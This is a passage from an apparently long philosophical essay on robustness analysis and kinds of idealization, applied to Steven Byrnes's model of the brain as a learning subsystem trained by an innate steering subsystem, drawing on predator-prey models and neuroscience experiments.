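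That last step seems wrong to me. A scientist who is unsure whether the difference matters gives some probability to each possibility, and the models were more likely to agree if it doesn't matter, so their agreement is a reason to worry less about clouds. But Harris is right that this is a discovery about the models, and something else has to connect them with the climate.

### The false assumptions that remain

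Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) argued that robustness analysis is a way of discovering hypotheses rather than confirming them. Modellers never manage to vary all of their idealizations, they said, so the "if" part of a robust theorem still contains falsehoods and can't describe a real causal mechanism. They also objected that models with so much in common are not independent.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni reply that a model contains two sorts of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism, such as that predators multiply by eating prey. Tractability assumptions make the mathematics manageable, such as that a predator's catch is exactly proportional to the number of prey. The models should share the substantial assumptions, which need support from other evidence, and differ in their tractability assumptions, which robustness analysis tests. Getting the same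 result without a particular tractability assumption is a reason to trust the result. Mäki's example of the closed economy lacked such a reason, since an assumption can make the equations solvable without making the result trustworthy.

The reply works only for assumptions that somebody has varied. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes that high confidence in a result would require showing that it doesn't depend on any of the false assumptions, though a small increase in confidence requires much less.

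A modeller might suspect that the Volterra principle depends on one of three false assumptions. The modeller gives a 30 per cent chance to the assumption that prey can't hide, 20 per cent to unlimited prey growth and 10 per cent to the assumption that the poison affects both species in proportion to their numbers. That leaves a 40 per cent chance that the principle depends on none of them. If the principle still holds when prey can hide, that chance rises to 57 per cent. If it then holds with limited prey growth, the chance rises to 80 per cent. It stays there until someone tests the assumption about the poison, and it doesn't account for false assumptions the modeller hasn't noticed.

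In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* (forthcoming in 2026), Lehtinen turns this kind of reasoning into rules. Getting a result from a new combination of assumptions should raise our confidence that it depends on the assumptions we kept, and lower our confidence that it depends on any we dropped. The increase is large enough to matter only if we seriously suspected the assumption we dropped. In the example above, if the modeller had given the assumption about hiding only a 1 per cent chance of being responsible, ruling it out would barely have raised confidence in the remaining assumptions. A long list of variations that preserve the result can therefore be weak evidence if nobody thought that any of them would matter.

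In 2025, Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober gave a new version of the old objection. They argued that it is a truth of logic that a given model implies a given result. In standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner already knows every such truth, so learning one can't change how likely anything is. Lehtinen answers that real scientists are not ideal reasoners and do learn from derivations. That must be right, since otherwise nobody would learn anything from a mathematical proof. But scientists learn from a derivation which assumptions the result depends on, and Lehtinen accepts that this alone is not empirical support.

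Observations can support a result indirectly. Scientists can check what climate models imply about past temperatures, but not yet what they project for the future. If several models show that both results depend on the same assumptions about carbon dioxide, the match with past temperatures is some evidence for the projection. The match would provide little support if the projection depended on some other assumption.

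Scientists also run climate models without the increase in carbon dioxide, and these runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. Like the row without predators in the table, this is evidence that the supposed cause is responsible for the result in the models. Varying only the other assumptions would not provide this evidence. Lehtinen thinks that even with such evidence, the indirect support from robustness may never be very strong.

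These replies all take for granted that one can identify the assumptions a result depends on, which Rice denies for many models.

### Who chose the models?

Modellers choose assumptions that they know how to work with and often start from one another's equations, so a set of models is not a random sample of the possibilities. Houkes and Vaesen (2012), in *Robust!*, argue that robustness analysis may therefore be of little or no use for evaluating models. According to *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, their main lesson is that the analysis is only as good as the credibility of the family the models come from.

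Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predators and prey, have also been used to study how technologies spread. A new product can be treated as a predator that takes customers from an old one. An analyst could vary the numbers in the equations, add a limit on the size of the market, and get the same result each time, but this would not show that products interact as predators and prey do. For fish, biologists have separate evidence that one species eats the other and multiplies as a result, so the same robust theorem can be useful there even if it is useless for products.

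A result that survives many easy changes to a model deserves less trust than one that survives the changes most likely to break it, so it helps to test those. In the predator–prey models, that means giving predators another source of food or a small appetite, and in Byrnes's model of the brain it means varying the details that neuroscientists most doubt. Knowing where the result fails is also useful. A farmer who knows that the Volterra principle depends on predators that live mainly on the pest can check what the predators eat.

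### Several models for different purposes

Scientists also use several models of one target without expecting them to agree. Weisberg calls this third kind of idealization multiple-models idealization. Levins gave a reason for it in the same 1966 paper, arguing that biologists can't make one model as general, realistic and precise as they would like all at once. So they may keep a simple model to understand predators in general and a detailed one to manage a particular fishery.

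Physicists use two models of the atomic nucleus that conflict if read literally. They treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid to estimate how much energy holds it together. They treat it as a set of particles occupying separate energy levels to explain why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable. They keep both models because they use each to answer a different question.

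In robustness analysis, by contrast, the models must address the same question, and disagreement suggests that the answer may depend on a false assumption. The liquid drop model's success in estimating energies doesn't make the separate energy levels any more credible. But if physicists used both models to calculate the same quantity, such as the energy needed to remove one neutron, agreement would be some evidence that neither model's peculiar assumptions had produced the answer.

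## The two-subsystem model of the brain: what it asserts, omits and distorts

Readers need to know which parts of Byrnes's model of the brain he means literally before they can vary its doubtful assumptions. He sets out the model in the chapters *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* and *Two subsystems* of his series. He published both in 2022 and last revised them in January 2026.

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random starting weights learns from scratch, and so, by his definition, does an empty flash drive. The Learning Subsystem consists of the parts that learn from scratch, and the Steering Subsystem consists of the rest.

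| Subsystem | Main parts | Share of brain volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Cortex (the outer layer, here including the hippocampus and part of the amygdala) and striatum (a deeper structure that helps animals choose actions) | about 80% |
| Learning | Cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement | about 10% |
| Steering | Hypothalamus (which regulates hunger, temperature and hormones), brainstem (which joins the brain to the spinal cord) and a few smaller structures | less than 10% |

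Byrnes estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. Until July 2024 his figure was 96 per cent. He lowered it because he no longer thought that all of the thalamus or all of the pallidum learns from scratch. The thalamus exchanges signals with the cortex, and the pallidum receives much of the striatum's output.

A part of the brain that learns from scratch still has innate learning rules, an innate plan of connections between areas, and innate settings such as how fast each area learns, so it is not a blank slate. Byrnes says that even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would count as learning from scratch. The learning also doesn't have to come from the outside world. For example, a bird could hatch with circuits that can recognize a good song but no built-in instructions for singing one. It could then learn the song by trial and error,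 and biologists would still rightly call the song innate.

### How the Steering Subsystem trains the Learning Subsystem

Byrnes thinks the Learning Subsystem relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever brings reward. The Steering Subsystem computes the reward. If a squirrel's cortex and a human's use roughly similar algorithms, Byrnes says, each learns things useful to its own species because the two receive different rewards. The human brainstem might reward gaining social status, and the squirrel's might reward burying nuts in autumn. Programmers can likewise train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing the reward and the input.

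Byrnes calls this example oversimplified, and it may be wrong for squirrels. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone, on liquid food, in cages with nothing to dig in. When he first gave them nuts, they made the movements of burying them on the bare floor. This looks more like an innate sequence of movements than a skill shaped by rewards. Byrnes's model allows for such sequences because the Steering Subsystem can also control behaviour directly, which is useful when an animal needs a behaviour from birth or when a single mistake would kill it.

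His main example is a mouse's response to a bird of prey. To a mouse, an approaching bird is a dark shape that expands in the upper part of its view. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes the mouse run, so the mouse does not have to learn what a bird is.

### Why the genome cannot attach a reflex to a learned concept

Mice also have a visual cortex, which is much better at recognizing objects, so it may seem wasteful for the brainstem to have visual circuits of its own. The neuroscientist David Linden considers this duplication a sign of clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes argues that it is unavoidable:

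1. To build a reflex, genes must guide a connection from the neurons that detect a cue to the neurons that produce the response.
2. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so whether any of its neurons come to detect expanding dark shapes, and which ones, depends on what happens during the animal's life.
3. The genome was fixed before any of this happened, so it contains no information about which neurons those will be.
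4. The reflex therefore needs a detector outside the cortex, in a place where genes can specify the wiring. For vision, this is the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem.

Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 neurons in a patch of mouse cortex end up detecting expanding shapes, and that which 20 do so is random. A connection that always started from the same neuron would carry the right signal in only one mouse out of 500.

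The argument depends on its second step. In an exchange below Byrnes's chapter on learning from scratch, a commenter called Jan points out that the cortex contains orderly maps in which neighbouring neurons respond to similar things. Mammals whose lineages separated as much as 64 million years ago share features of these maps. If the detectors for expanding shapes always made up a fifth of one particular cluster, a reflex with 50 connections from that cluster would have about ten useful ones. Even learned abilities can end up in predictable places. Reading is too recent for a dedicated brain area to have evolved, yet in most literate adults roughly the same patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words.

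So the argument doesn't rule out innate connections to coarse features of the cortex, such as the region that handles the upper part of the visual field. It is much stronger against innate connections to concepts like debt or popularity. People learn these concepts in different ways, some never learn them, and a connection to the right region would still not pick out the right concept.

### How learned concepts come to trigger innate reactions

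People do react to debt and popularity, sometimes by sweating or blushing, so learned concepts must somehow trigger innate reactions. Byrnes proposes that they do this through circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he places mainly in the striatum. Each one receives many signals from the cortex and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal to run.

Imagine a mouse that often hears a hawk's cry just before the hawk appears. The reflex fires each time, whether or not the mouse has learned anything. Let s be 1 if the reflex fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be how strongly the cry leads a Thought Assessor to predict that it will fire. The simplest learning rule corrects part of the error after each cry, here 30 per cent:

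new p = p + 0.3(s − p)

Starting from zero, p rises to 0.30 after one encounter, 0.51 after two and 0.83 after five. The mouse can now prepare to run when it hears the cry. The genome had to specify only which signal to predict and how to learn from errors, not which neurons would represent the cry.

According to Asterisk, Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these circuits. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, while others predict specific reactions or tastes. The Steering Subsystem combines their predictions with its own information about the body and returns an evaluation, which may differ from the overall prediction. An experiment shows why separate predictions could be useful. Rats had learned that a cue meant a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When experimenters made them short of salt for the first time, the rats approached the cue eagerly, before they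 had ever tasted salt in that state. A single learned score for the cue would still have been negative, but a prediction of salt, combined with the body's new need for it, could make the cue attractive at once.

Adam Marblestone, the neuroscientist who wrote the Asterisk essay, reached a related view independently. In 2016 he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specific training signals, each of which might train a different part of the cortex. He now combines this idea with Byrnes's division. He cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions contained many special-purpose circuits and the cortex mostly repeated a general-purpose one. But the special-purpose circuits could all be simple reflexes, so the finding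 is weaker evidence that they train the cortex. Fruit flies provide more direct support, because they have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. Marblestone still describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

### The triune brain

The division resembles an older one that neuroscientists have abandoned. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized the triune brain theory, which held that the human brain has three layers that evolved one after another: a "reptilian" brain, a "limbic system" associated with emotion, and a neocortex responsible for reasoning. Byrnes calls the theory rubbish but admits that his own sounds a little like it.

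| Structure | In the triune brain | In Byrnes's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brainstem | Reptilian brain | Steering |
| Basal ganglia | Reptilian brain | Striatum in Learning, parts of the pallidum in Steering |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic system | Steering |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | Limbic system | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |

He objects that the three layers group structures that don't belong together, either by what they do or by how they develop in the embryo. He also argues that the evolutionary story is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all three supposed layers.

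Byrnes keeps the idea that a learning system receives guidance from a more fixed one. He thinks both are ancient and evolved together. Even in fruit flies, smells reach both the mushroom body, where the fly learns about them, and the lateral horn, a separate region he compares to the Steering Subsystem. But the learning side grew much larger in some lineages. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 22 per cent of brain volume in frogs, 51 per cent in chickens, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 87 per cent in humans.

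He also rejects the popular picture of reason struggling against primitive urges. In his view, a hunger striker's wish for freedom and wish for food both depend on innate drives. He criticizes Jeff Hawkins, who divides the brain in a similar way, for assigning noble aims to the cortex and crude ones to the "old brain".

### What Byrnes asserts, leaves out and simplifies

Byrnes asserts the following as literally true, at least in broad outline:

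- The cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch.
- The hypothalamus and brainstem do little or no learning from scratch.
- All human motivation comes, directly or indirectly, from innate drives in the Steering Subsystem.

He leaves out:

- how the learning algorithms work, which he thinks would help people make AI powerful much more than it would help them make it safe;
- most of the cortex's internal organization, including the 180 areas that Glasser and colleagues distinguished in 2016;
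- what physically changes when the brain learns, which is usually assumed to be the strength of connections between neurons;
- most circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, including those behind human social instincts, which nobody has worked out.

He describes other parts of the model as simplified, or as partly a matter of choice:

- The squirrel's reward for burying nuts is a cartoon of a more complicated process.
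- "Useless at birth" ignores learning in the womb.
- Some steering circuits change with experience, and in principle there is a grey area between such changes and learning from scratch.
- A few small structures may be on the wrong side. The olfactory bulb, for example, develops as part of the cortex but may work more like the thalamus.
- When a connection runs from the cortex or striatum to the brainstem, he finds it "a little bit arbitrary" which subsystem it belongs to.

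Evidence that a newborn's cortex controls useful behaviour without having learned to would count against the model. The model is compatible with the discovery of another hundred cortical areas, because Byrnes never denied that they exist.

### Does the cortex start out useless?

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the 2026 revision, Byrnes says that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch. They think evolution built specialized abilities into it. Other researchers compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, however, says the cortex does learn from scratch, and George Ellis and Mark Solms draw a boundary similar to the model's in *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*. Byrnes can't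 tell what most neuroscientists think, because few of them have asked the question in this form.

The best evidence of innate structure comes from vision. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond mainly to edges at one particular angle, and in cats these neurons form an orderly map. Crair, Gillespie and Stryker (1998), in *The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns in Cat Visual Cortex*, compared kittens that could see with kittens whose eyelids they had kept closed. Kittens normally open their eyes about a week after birth. The maps were present by two weeks of age and developed identically in both groups until nearly three weeks. After that, the neurons' responses deteriorated in the kittens that couldn't see.

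This rules out the idea that the visual cortex is randomly wired until an animal sees, but it less clearly refutes Byrnes. He suggests that before the eyes open, the cortex may learn from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina as though they were images. Jan replies that blocking these waves badly disrupts the visual cortex, though that result fits Byrnes's suggestion. Jan's broader objection is that the brain has no moment at which construction ends and learning begins, because neurons are already active while they are still making and losing connections.

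In *The Emergence of Functional Microcircuits in Visual Cortex*, Ko and colleagues (2013) recorded how neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex of young mice responded to images, then tested which of them were connected. When the mice first opened their eyes, individual neurons were already selective, but neurons with similar responses were no more likely than others to be connected. They became more likely to be connected later. These findings partly support each side, since the cortex had useful structure before the mice had seen anything, but some of its fine wiring still looked unorganized.

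The definition of learning from scratch concerns outputs that help the animal, and a neuron that prefers vertical edges doesn't help unless something uses its signal. Studies of behaviour are therefore more relevant. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who argue that the human cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond. In 1982 Carter and colleagues reported that infant rats appeared to suckle normally after surgeons had removed their cortex. Such results show that the brainstem can support such behaviour without the cortex, but not that an intact newborn cortex contributes nothing. Tests on older infants are hard to interpret because a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn.

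Byrnes also argues that the genome is too small to specify the connections of each granule cell in the cerebellum separately. The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion of these tiny neurons, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. The genome holds less than a gigabyte (8 billion bits), or at most about 0.16 bits per granule cell. If chance settles the details of the wiring, whatever receives the cells' output has to learn what that output means. Genes could still produce an orderly pattern by applying one short rule many times, so the arithmetic alone doesn't prove that the wiring is random. Better evidence comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which have different connections in the corresponding part of the mushroom body. Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates, and Jan doubts that the wiring into the cortex is random even at a small scale.

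Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has assumed for years that these regions learn from scratch and has kept finding satisfying explanations of facts about the brain and behaviour. This is weak evidence as long as the same person chooses the facts and judges the explanations. It would be stronger if someone who assumed that the cortex is innately skilled had tried to explain the same facts and failed.

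### Does the Steering Subsystem learn?

The hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience. Byrnes gives three examples: mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, rats that repeatedly run short of salt develop a stronger appetite for it, and the superior colliculus keeps its maps of sight and sound aligned even when an animal wears prism glasses. He compares these changes to updates of the variables in a video game that record a player's health or score. A program can update such variables without learning in the sense that a neural network does. The fight circuit may need only one variable, and the superior colliculus perhaps eight, whereas a learning algorithm may adjust millions.

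Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) studied the first example. They let male mice win fights on successive days and found that this strengthened a connection from a region at the edge of the amygdala to neurons in the hypothalamus. About a quarter of the mice did not become more aggressive, and in those mice the connection did not strengthen. When the experimenters used light to strengthen it, the training had a larger effect. This fits Byrnes's comparison with a counter quite well.

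*Past Experience Shapes the Neural Circuits Recruited for Future Learning* (Sharpe et al., 2021) reports a finding that fits the two-subsystem model less well. The researchers used light to silence a group of neurons in the hypothalamus while rats learned that a cue predicted a shock. Rats with no previous training learned normally, but silencing the neurons impaired learning in rats that had earlier learned about rewards. A circuit whose role in learning depends on what the animal learned before doesn't behave much like a simple counter. The experiment makes Byrnes's impression that real cases fall cleanly into one category or the other look too optimistic, though it doesn't show that the hypothalamus stores the association, since it may only send a signal that another region needs in order to learn.

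### Do all desires come from innate drives?

In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that even compassion and the desire for justice come directly or indirectly from a reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Others think that reason alone can produce such desires, a view he reports hearing from a prominent funder of AI safety work.

He gives three reasons in the 2026 announcement. First, if programmers set the reward of a game-playing system such as MuZero to zero, it acts at random and never develops a goal of its own. Second, researchers have found that some groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control parenting and sociability, and others control aggression. Third, following David Hume, he holds that facts about how the world is cannot imply how it ought to be, so a cortex that only predicted its inputs would have no goals.

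MuZero shows that a reinforcement learner needs some source of reward, but it doesn't show where the brain's reward comes from. The rodent studies do give evidence about its location. Byrnes expects the same to hold for humans, though compassion for strangers is very different from a mouse caring for its pups. Hume's principle is about logical entailment, so it leaves open whether some process in the cortex could cause a person to want something.

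There is also good evidence that the cortex influences the brain's reward signals. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which is part of the brainstem, fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Starkweather and colleagues (2018) recorded from these neurons while mice smelled an odour and then waited for water. In one version the water always came, and in the other it came in 90 per cent of trials, so a mouse that had waited a long time had to judge whether the water was still coming. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex changed the dopamine signals only in the second version. The cortex apparently supplied the mouse's estimate of whether the water would arrive.

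This would refute a model in which the brainstem computed its signals without help, but Byrnes accepts that activity in the cortex feeds into these calculations. Songbirds raise a harder problem. Asterisk describes dopamine neurons that respond when a young bird's note moves closer to its tutor's song or further from it. The bird had to memorize that song, so part of what determines the reward is learned. Byrnes can reply that the drive to copy the tutor is innate and only the song is learned. That is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, because almost any learned desire could result from an innate drive applied to learned material. To refute the claim, experimenters would have to find an animal that comes to value something new without any circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem contributing to that value.

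Recordings from the whole brain show how closely the two subsystems are connected. For *A Brain-Wide Map of Neural Activity During Complex Behaviour*, the International Brain Laboratory (2025) recorded from 621,733 neurons in 279 areas of the brain in 139 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mice earned water by turning a wheel to bring it to the centre. Activity related to the coming movement and to the reward appeared almost everywhere, in the brainstem as well as the cortex. For long stretches the pattern appeared on one side 80 per cent of the time, and the mice learned to expect it there. A companion study found traces of this expectation in at least 20 to 30 per cent of the brain regions it examined, including one in the brainstem that helps control movement.

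Finding a learned expectation in brainstem activity does not show that the brainstem learned it, because the signal may have come from the cortex or striatum, as Byrnes's model would allow. To find out, experimenters would have to silence those regions in trained mice and see whether brainstem activity still reflected which side was more likely. If it did, at least some of the learning that Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem would also be happening outside it, in the brainstem.

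## Which kind of idealization the two-subsystem model is

Nobody appears to have published a classification of Byrnes's model as an idealization, so the arguments below are original and untested. The model could be a plain hypothesis with nothing idealized, a Galilean idealization, a minimalist one, one of several models for different aims, or a holistic distortion. The choice matters because each needs a different defence. For a hypothesis, Byrnes needs evidence that it is true, while for a Galilean idealization he needs only to show that the error is small enough for the conclusion at hand. The model's many claims may not all be of the same kind.

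### A hypothesis that others could use as an idealization

Byrnes thinks the cortex does learn from scratch, so he isn't idealizing when he says it does. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he calls this a hypothesis and lists researchers who would accept or reject it. Those who would reject it include Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as running probabilistic programs. There is no such dispute about frictionless planes, which everyone agrees don't exist.

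Byrnes also treats the claim as a hypothesis when evidence goes against it. When he stopped believing that the whole thalamus learns from scratch, he changed the model instead of keeping the old version as a convenient simplification. By Mäki's test, then, anything false in the central claim is a mistake rather than a deliberate simplification.

The best objection is that this depends on who is using the model. A psychologist who believes that evolution built a sense of number into the cortex could still assume that the cortex learns from scratch to study hunger. Physicists similarly calculate with fixed electron orbits that they no longer believe in. The assumption is an idealization for this psychologist, and it is harmless if an innate sense of number makes no difference to hunger.

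The objection is correct. If Byrnes turns out to be wrong, other people can still keep some of his conclusions, provided they can show that his error doesn't affect them, but it would still be an error on his part. He also makes a few assumptions that he knows are false, such as that the cortex has learned nothing before birth, and those are idealizations for him too.

### Can the division be relaxed by degrees?

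One could also read Byrnes's model as a Galilean idealization, a first version to which someone will later add degrees of innateness and plasticity.

A plan to correct a model later doesn't make its present conclusions any safer. In an earlier example from neuroscience, the physicist Nicolas Rashevsky proposed in 1934 to start with the essential features of a biological system and add the rest as second, third and higher approximations. Chirimuuta (2024), in *From the Reflex Machine to the Changeable Brain*, reports that colleagues who knew more biology found his models too unrealistic to be useful.

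The difficulty is that, in Byrnes's division, a part of the brain either learns from scratch or it doesn't, so his definition contains no number that one could change gradually, as one can change the amplitude of a pendulum. Moving the thalamus from one list to the other corrects the model but leaves the division as sharp as before.

On the rival view that evolution has "pretrained" the cortex, the amount of pretraining can serve as a suitable number. Programmers often train a neural network on one task before transferring it to another, and they can choose how much of this pretraining to do. Learning from scratch is the case with none. If evolution pretrained the cortex only a little, Byrnes's model may be nearly right. Experimenters could estimate the amount by comparing what a newborn's cortex can do with what an adult's can.

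We can also relax the argument that genes cannot attach a reflex to a learned concept. In the earlier mouse example, a reflex draws 50 connections from 10,000 neurons, 20 of which are detectors. If the cortex develops in a partly predictable way, genes could aim those connections at a smaller group of neurons that contains all 20 detectors.

| Size of the group that genes can aim at | Chance that a connection starts from a detector | Expected useful connections out of 50 |
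| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 neurons | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 neurons | 2% | 1 |
| 100 neurons | 20% | 10 |

Byrnes's conclusion holds in the first row and probably fails in the last, where ten good connections might be enough to trigger the reflex. This is a Galilean correction because it shows roughly how orderly the cortex would have to be for the argument to fail. For a concept like debt, there is little for genes to target, so the first row applies and the argument holds.

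However, a small initial bias could have large effects. Human newborns tend to look at faces, and this affects what their cortex has a chance to learn. Byrnes attributes the tendency to the brainstem, so his model already includes it. But if the cortex had a slight bias of its own that influenced everything it learned later, a model without that bias might be badly wrong.

Luo and Chua don't require a modeller to have started from the more realistic version, so it doesn't matter that Byrnes never had a graded model to simplify. The Galilean reading therefore works for particular inferences that someone has checked in this way. But it doesn't describe what Byrnes is doing, since he thinks nearly all the real cases are clear and doesn't plan to replace the division with a scale.

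### Why animals come to want different things

Byrnes's comparison of squirrels and humans looks like a minimalist explanation. Suppose the two species learn in roughly the same way but receive different rewards, and that a squirrel with human rewards would come to want what humans want, as far as its body and abilities allowed. Then the rewards are the difference-maker, and the explanation can leave out how the cortex learns.

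The supposition about swapping rewards is the hardest to support. Programmers can do the equivalent with a game-playing system, but nobody can give a squirrel a human hypothalamus. Biologists have come closest with birds. Newly hatched chickens and quail each prefer the maternal call of their own species. In 2001 Evan Balaban and colleagues reported that chicks preferred the quail call if, as embryos, they had received a transplant of quail tissue from around the developing midbrain. Most of the rest of their brain was still a chicken's. This is good evidence that the source of an innate preference lies outside the parts that Byrnes says learn from scratch, but it doesn't show what such a bird would want after a year of learning.

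The evidence from people is less clear. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but don't care about either. This fits the idea that similar learning machinery with different drives leads to different desires, but these people may also differ from others in their cortex.

Byrnes also gives the example of a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. He places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, so a loss in that subsystem changed what she avoids. He could answer that the amygdala passes predictions to the Steering Subsystem, and that without it the right thoughts no longer trigger her innate reactions. That may be true, but then both subsystems affect what a person wants. Rewards can explain the contrast between two species only if their learning machinery is similar enough.

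The difference-maker also changes when we compare members of the same species. If one sister wants to be a violinist and the other a surgeon, their innate drives may be almost identical, and what each has learned explains most of the difference. The model is compatible with such differences but does little to explain them.

The model explains even less about how the cortex reasons. Someone who knows only that the cortex learns cannot explain why people recognize a face instantly but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers. This objection limits the minimalist reading without refuting it, because a model that is minimal for one phenomenon can still leave out most of what is needed to explain another. Byrnes deliberately leaves out the learning algorithms and makes no false claim about them, so the omission is an abstraction.

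### Other models of the same brain

One could reply that Byrnes's model is meant only to explain motivation, and that other models exist to explain reasoning. Veit (2020), in *Model Pluralism*, distinguishes several versions of this idea. A fairly mild version holds that scientists need different models for different aspects of a phenomenon, and Veit thinks this is becoming the dominant view among philosophers of science. He defends a stronger version, that scientists need several models for almost any single aspect.

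The mild version describes how Byrnes's model relates to a map of the cortex. A surgeon can use a map of 180 cortical areas without caring where motivation comes from, and Byrnes can discuss motivation without the map. But the mild version doesn't describe his disagreement with evolutionary psychologists. They and Byrnes give incompatible answers about whether the cortex has useful abilities that it didn't learn, and having different aims can't make both answers right.

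Weisberg's categories are disputed. In *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, Walmsley (2018) argues that Weisberg's minimalist idealization is "too minimal" and that his account of multiple models misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way in which scientists use many models together. Whether or not Walmsley is right, calling Byrnes's model one of several is not a reason to trust a conclusion drawn from it.

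Veit's stronger version does usefully suggest building a second model of motivation. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex and its neighbours are organized instead of from the brainstem. Byrnes replied that, in the examples he had seen, it made more sense to count the circuitry as part of the brainstem and hypothalamus.

A modeller could build two versions of the model, one with all of an animal's drives in one small region and one without that restriction. Any conclusion that requires only that learning something new is rewarding would be the same in both. The conclusion that all the drives are in one small region, where a researcher could hope to find them, would hold only in the first.

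### Does the brain have a simple core?

The case for holistic distortion begins with the claim that each part of the brain responds to so many others that a model treating two of them separately will misdescribe both. The most thorough recent study of such simplifications is the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), which Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, calls a landmark in the philosophy of neuroscience.

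Chirimuuta discusses how neuroscientists make the brain manageable by describing it with mathematics, studying its parts in isolation, and comparing it to machines. Byrnes relies mainly on the last two, since he divides the brain into parts and compares one of them to machine learning. Scientists might prefer simple models either because they think nature is simple underneath, which would make a simpler theory more likely to be true, or because human minds are limited and need simplicity. Chirimuuta favours the second explanation. If she is right, the success of a simple model is not by itself evidence that the brain has a simple core.

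Chirimuuta calls her own position haptic realism, after the word for active touch. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, she explains that scientific knowledge comes from researchers interacting with the things they study. They shape those things, in thought and in the laboratory, to find the causes that matter most for prediction and control. What they learn can be useful even if it doesn't show what the brain is like apart from that interaction.

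Her main warning from history is the reflex theory, which dominated the study of the nervous system in the early twentieth century. Its supporters thought that all behaviour was built from simple reflexes. Charles Sherrington removed the cortex, and sometimes the whole head, from cats and dogs to observe their reflexes without interference from higher parts of the brain. Ivan Pavlov held that animals are born with some reflexes, such as salivating at food, and acquire the rest by associating new stimuli with the inborn ones.

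The theory needed the basic reflexes to be stable elements of behaviour, but they changed with what the rest of the body was doing. According to Chirimuuta, even Sherrington noticed that the area of skin from which he could trigger a reflex moved when the animal's posture changed.

Like Pavlov's model, Byrnes's starts with innate reactions and adds learned predictions that come to trigger them. But Byrnes doesn't claim that planning or reasoning is made of reflexes, and he doesn't think the innate part is simple. He compares the Steering Subsystem to the code in tax software that implements one special rule after another. He doesn't need the learning side to be simple either, since he would accept a cortex with thousands of learning algorithms. The boundary between the two subsystems is the simplest part of his model, and Chirimuuta's warning applies there.

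In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor questions how much follows from such warnings. Chirimuuta's position lies between scientific realism and the view that scientists construct what they describe, and Figdor thinks it is much closer to the second. The question in her title is fair, because scientists had observations that contradicted the reflex theory and didn't have to reject it for being simple. The history is a good reason to ask whether the parts of a brain behave the same way in isolation as they do together, but it can't show whether Byrnes's two subsystems do.

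### How separable are the two subsystems?

Byrnes's division fails Herbert Simon's test of near-decomposability because its two subsystems interact strongly and quickly. Rewards from the Steering Subsystem strongly affect what the cortex learns, and signals from the cortex affect the rewards within seconds.

But the model can still hold when the subsystems interact strongly in this way. It requires the Steering Subsystem's rule for responding to signals to stay much the same while the signals change. A football referee and the players react to each other throughout a match without changing the rules of football. The two subsystems could interact just as closely and still be separable in the way Byrnes needs.

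The results of the experiments in the previous section are mixed. Infant rats can suckle without a cortex, so at least some innate responses don't depend on the learning side in the short term. When experimenters silenced part of the prefrontal cortex, dopamine signals changed as one would expect if a fixed rule had lost one of its inputs, although other explanations are possible.

Other results show that experience can change the rule. In the mice that became more aggressive after winning fights, the change looks like a small adjustment to one drive. The group of neurons in the rat hypothalamus is a harder case, because its role in learning depended on the animal's history, much as Sherrington's reflexes depended on posture.

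Nobody knows how much such changes add up to over a lifetime, and even very slow ones could matter. Suppose that an innate drive has strength a, which starts at 10, and that a learned liking w starts at the same value. Experience pushes the liking 1 unit above the drive, while the drive creeps towards the liking at a thousandth of the speed of learning. With time in days,

dw/dt = a + 1 − w

da/dt = 0.001(w − a)

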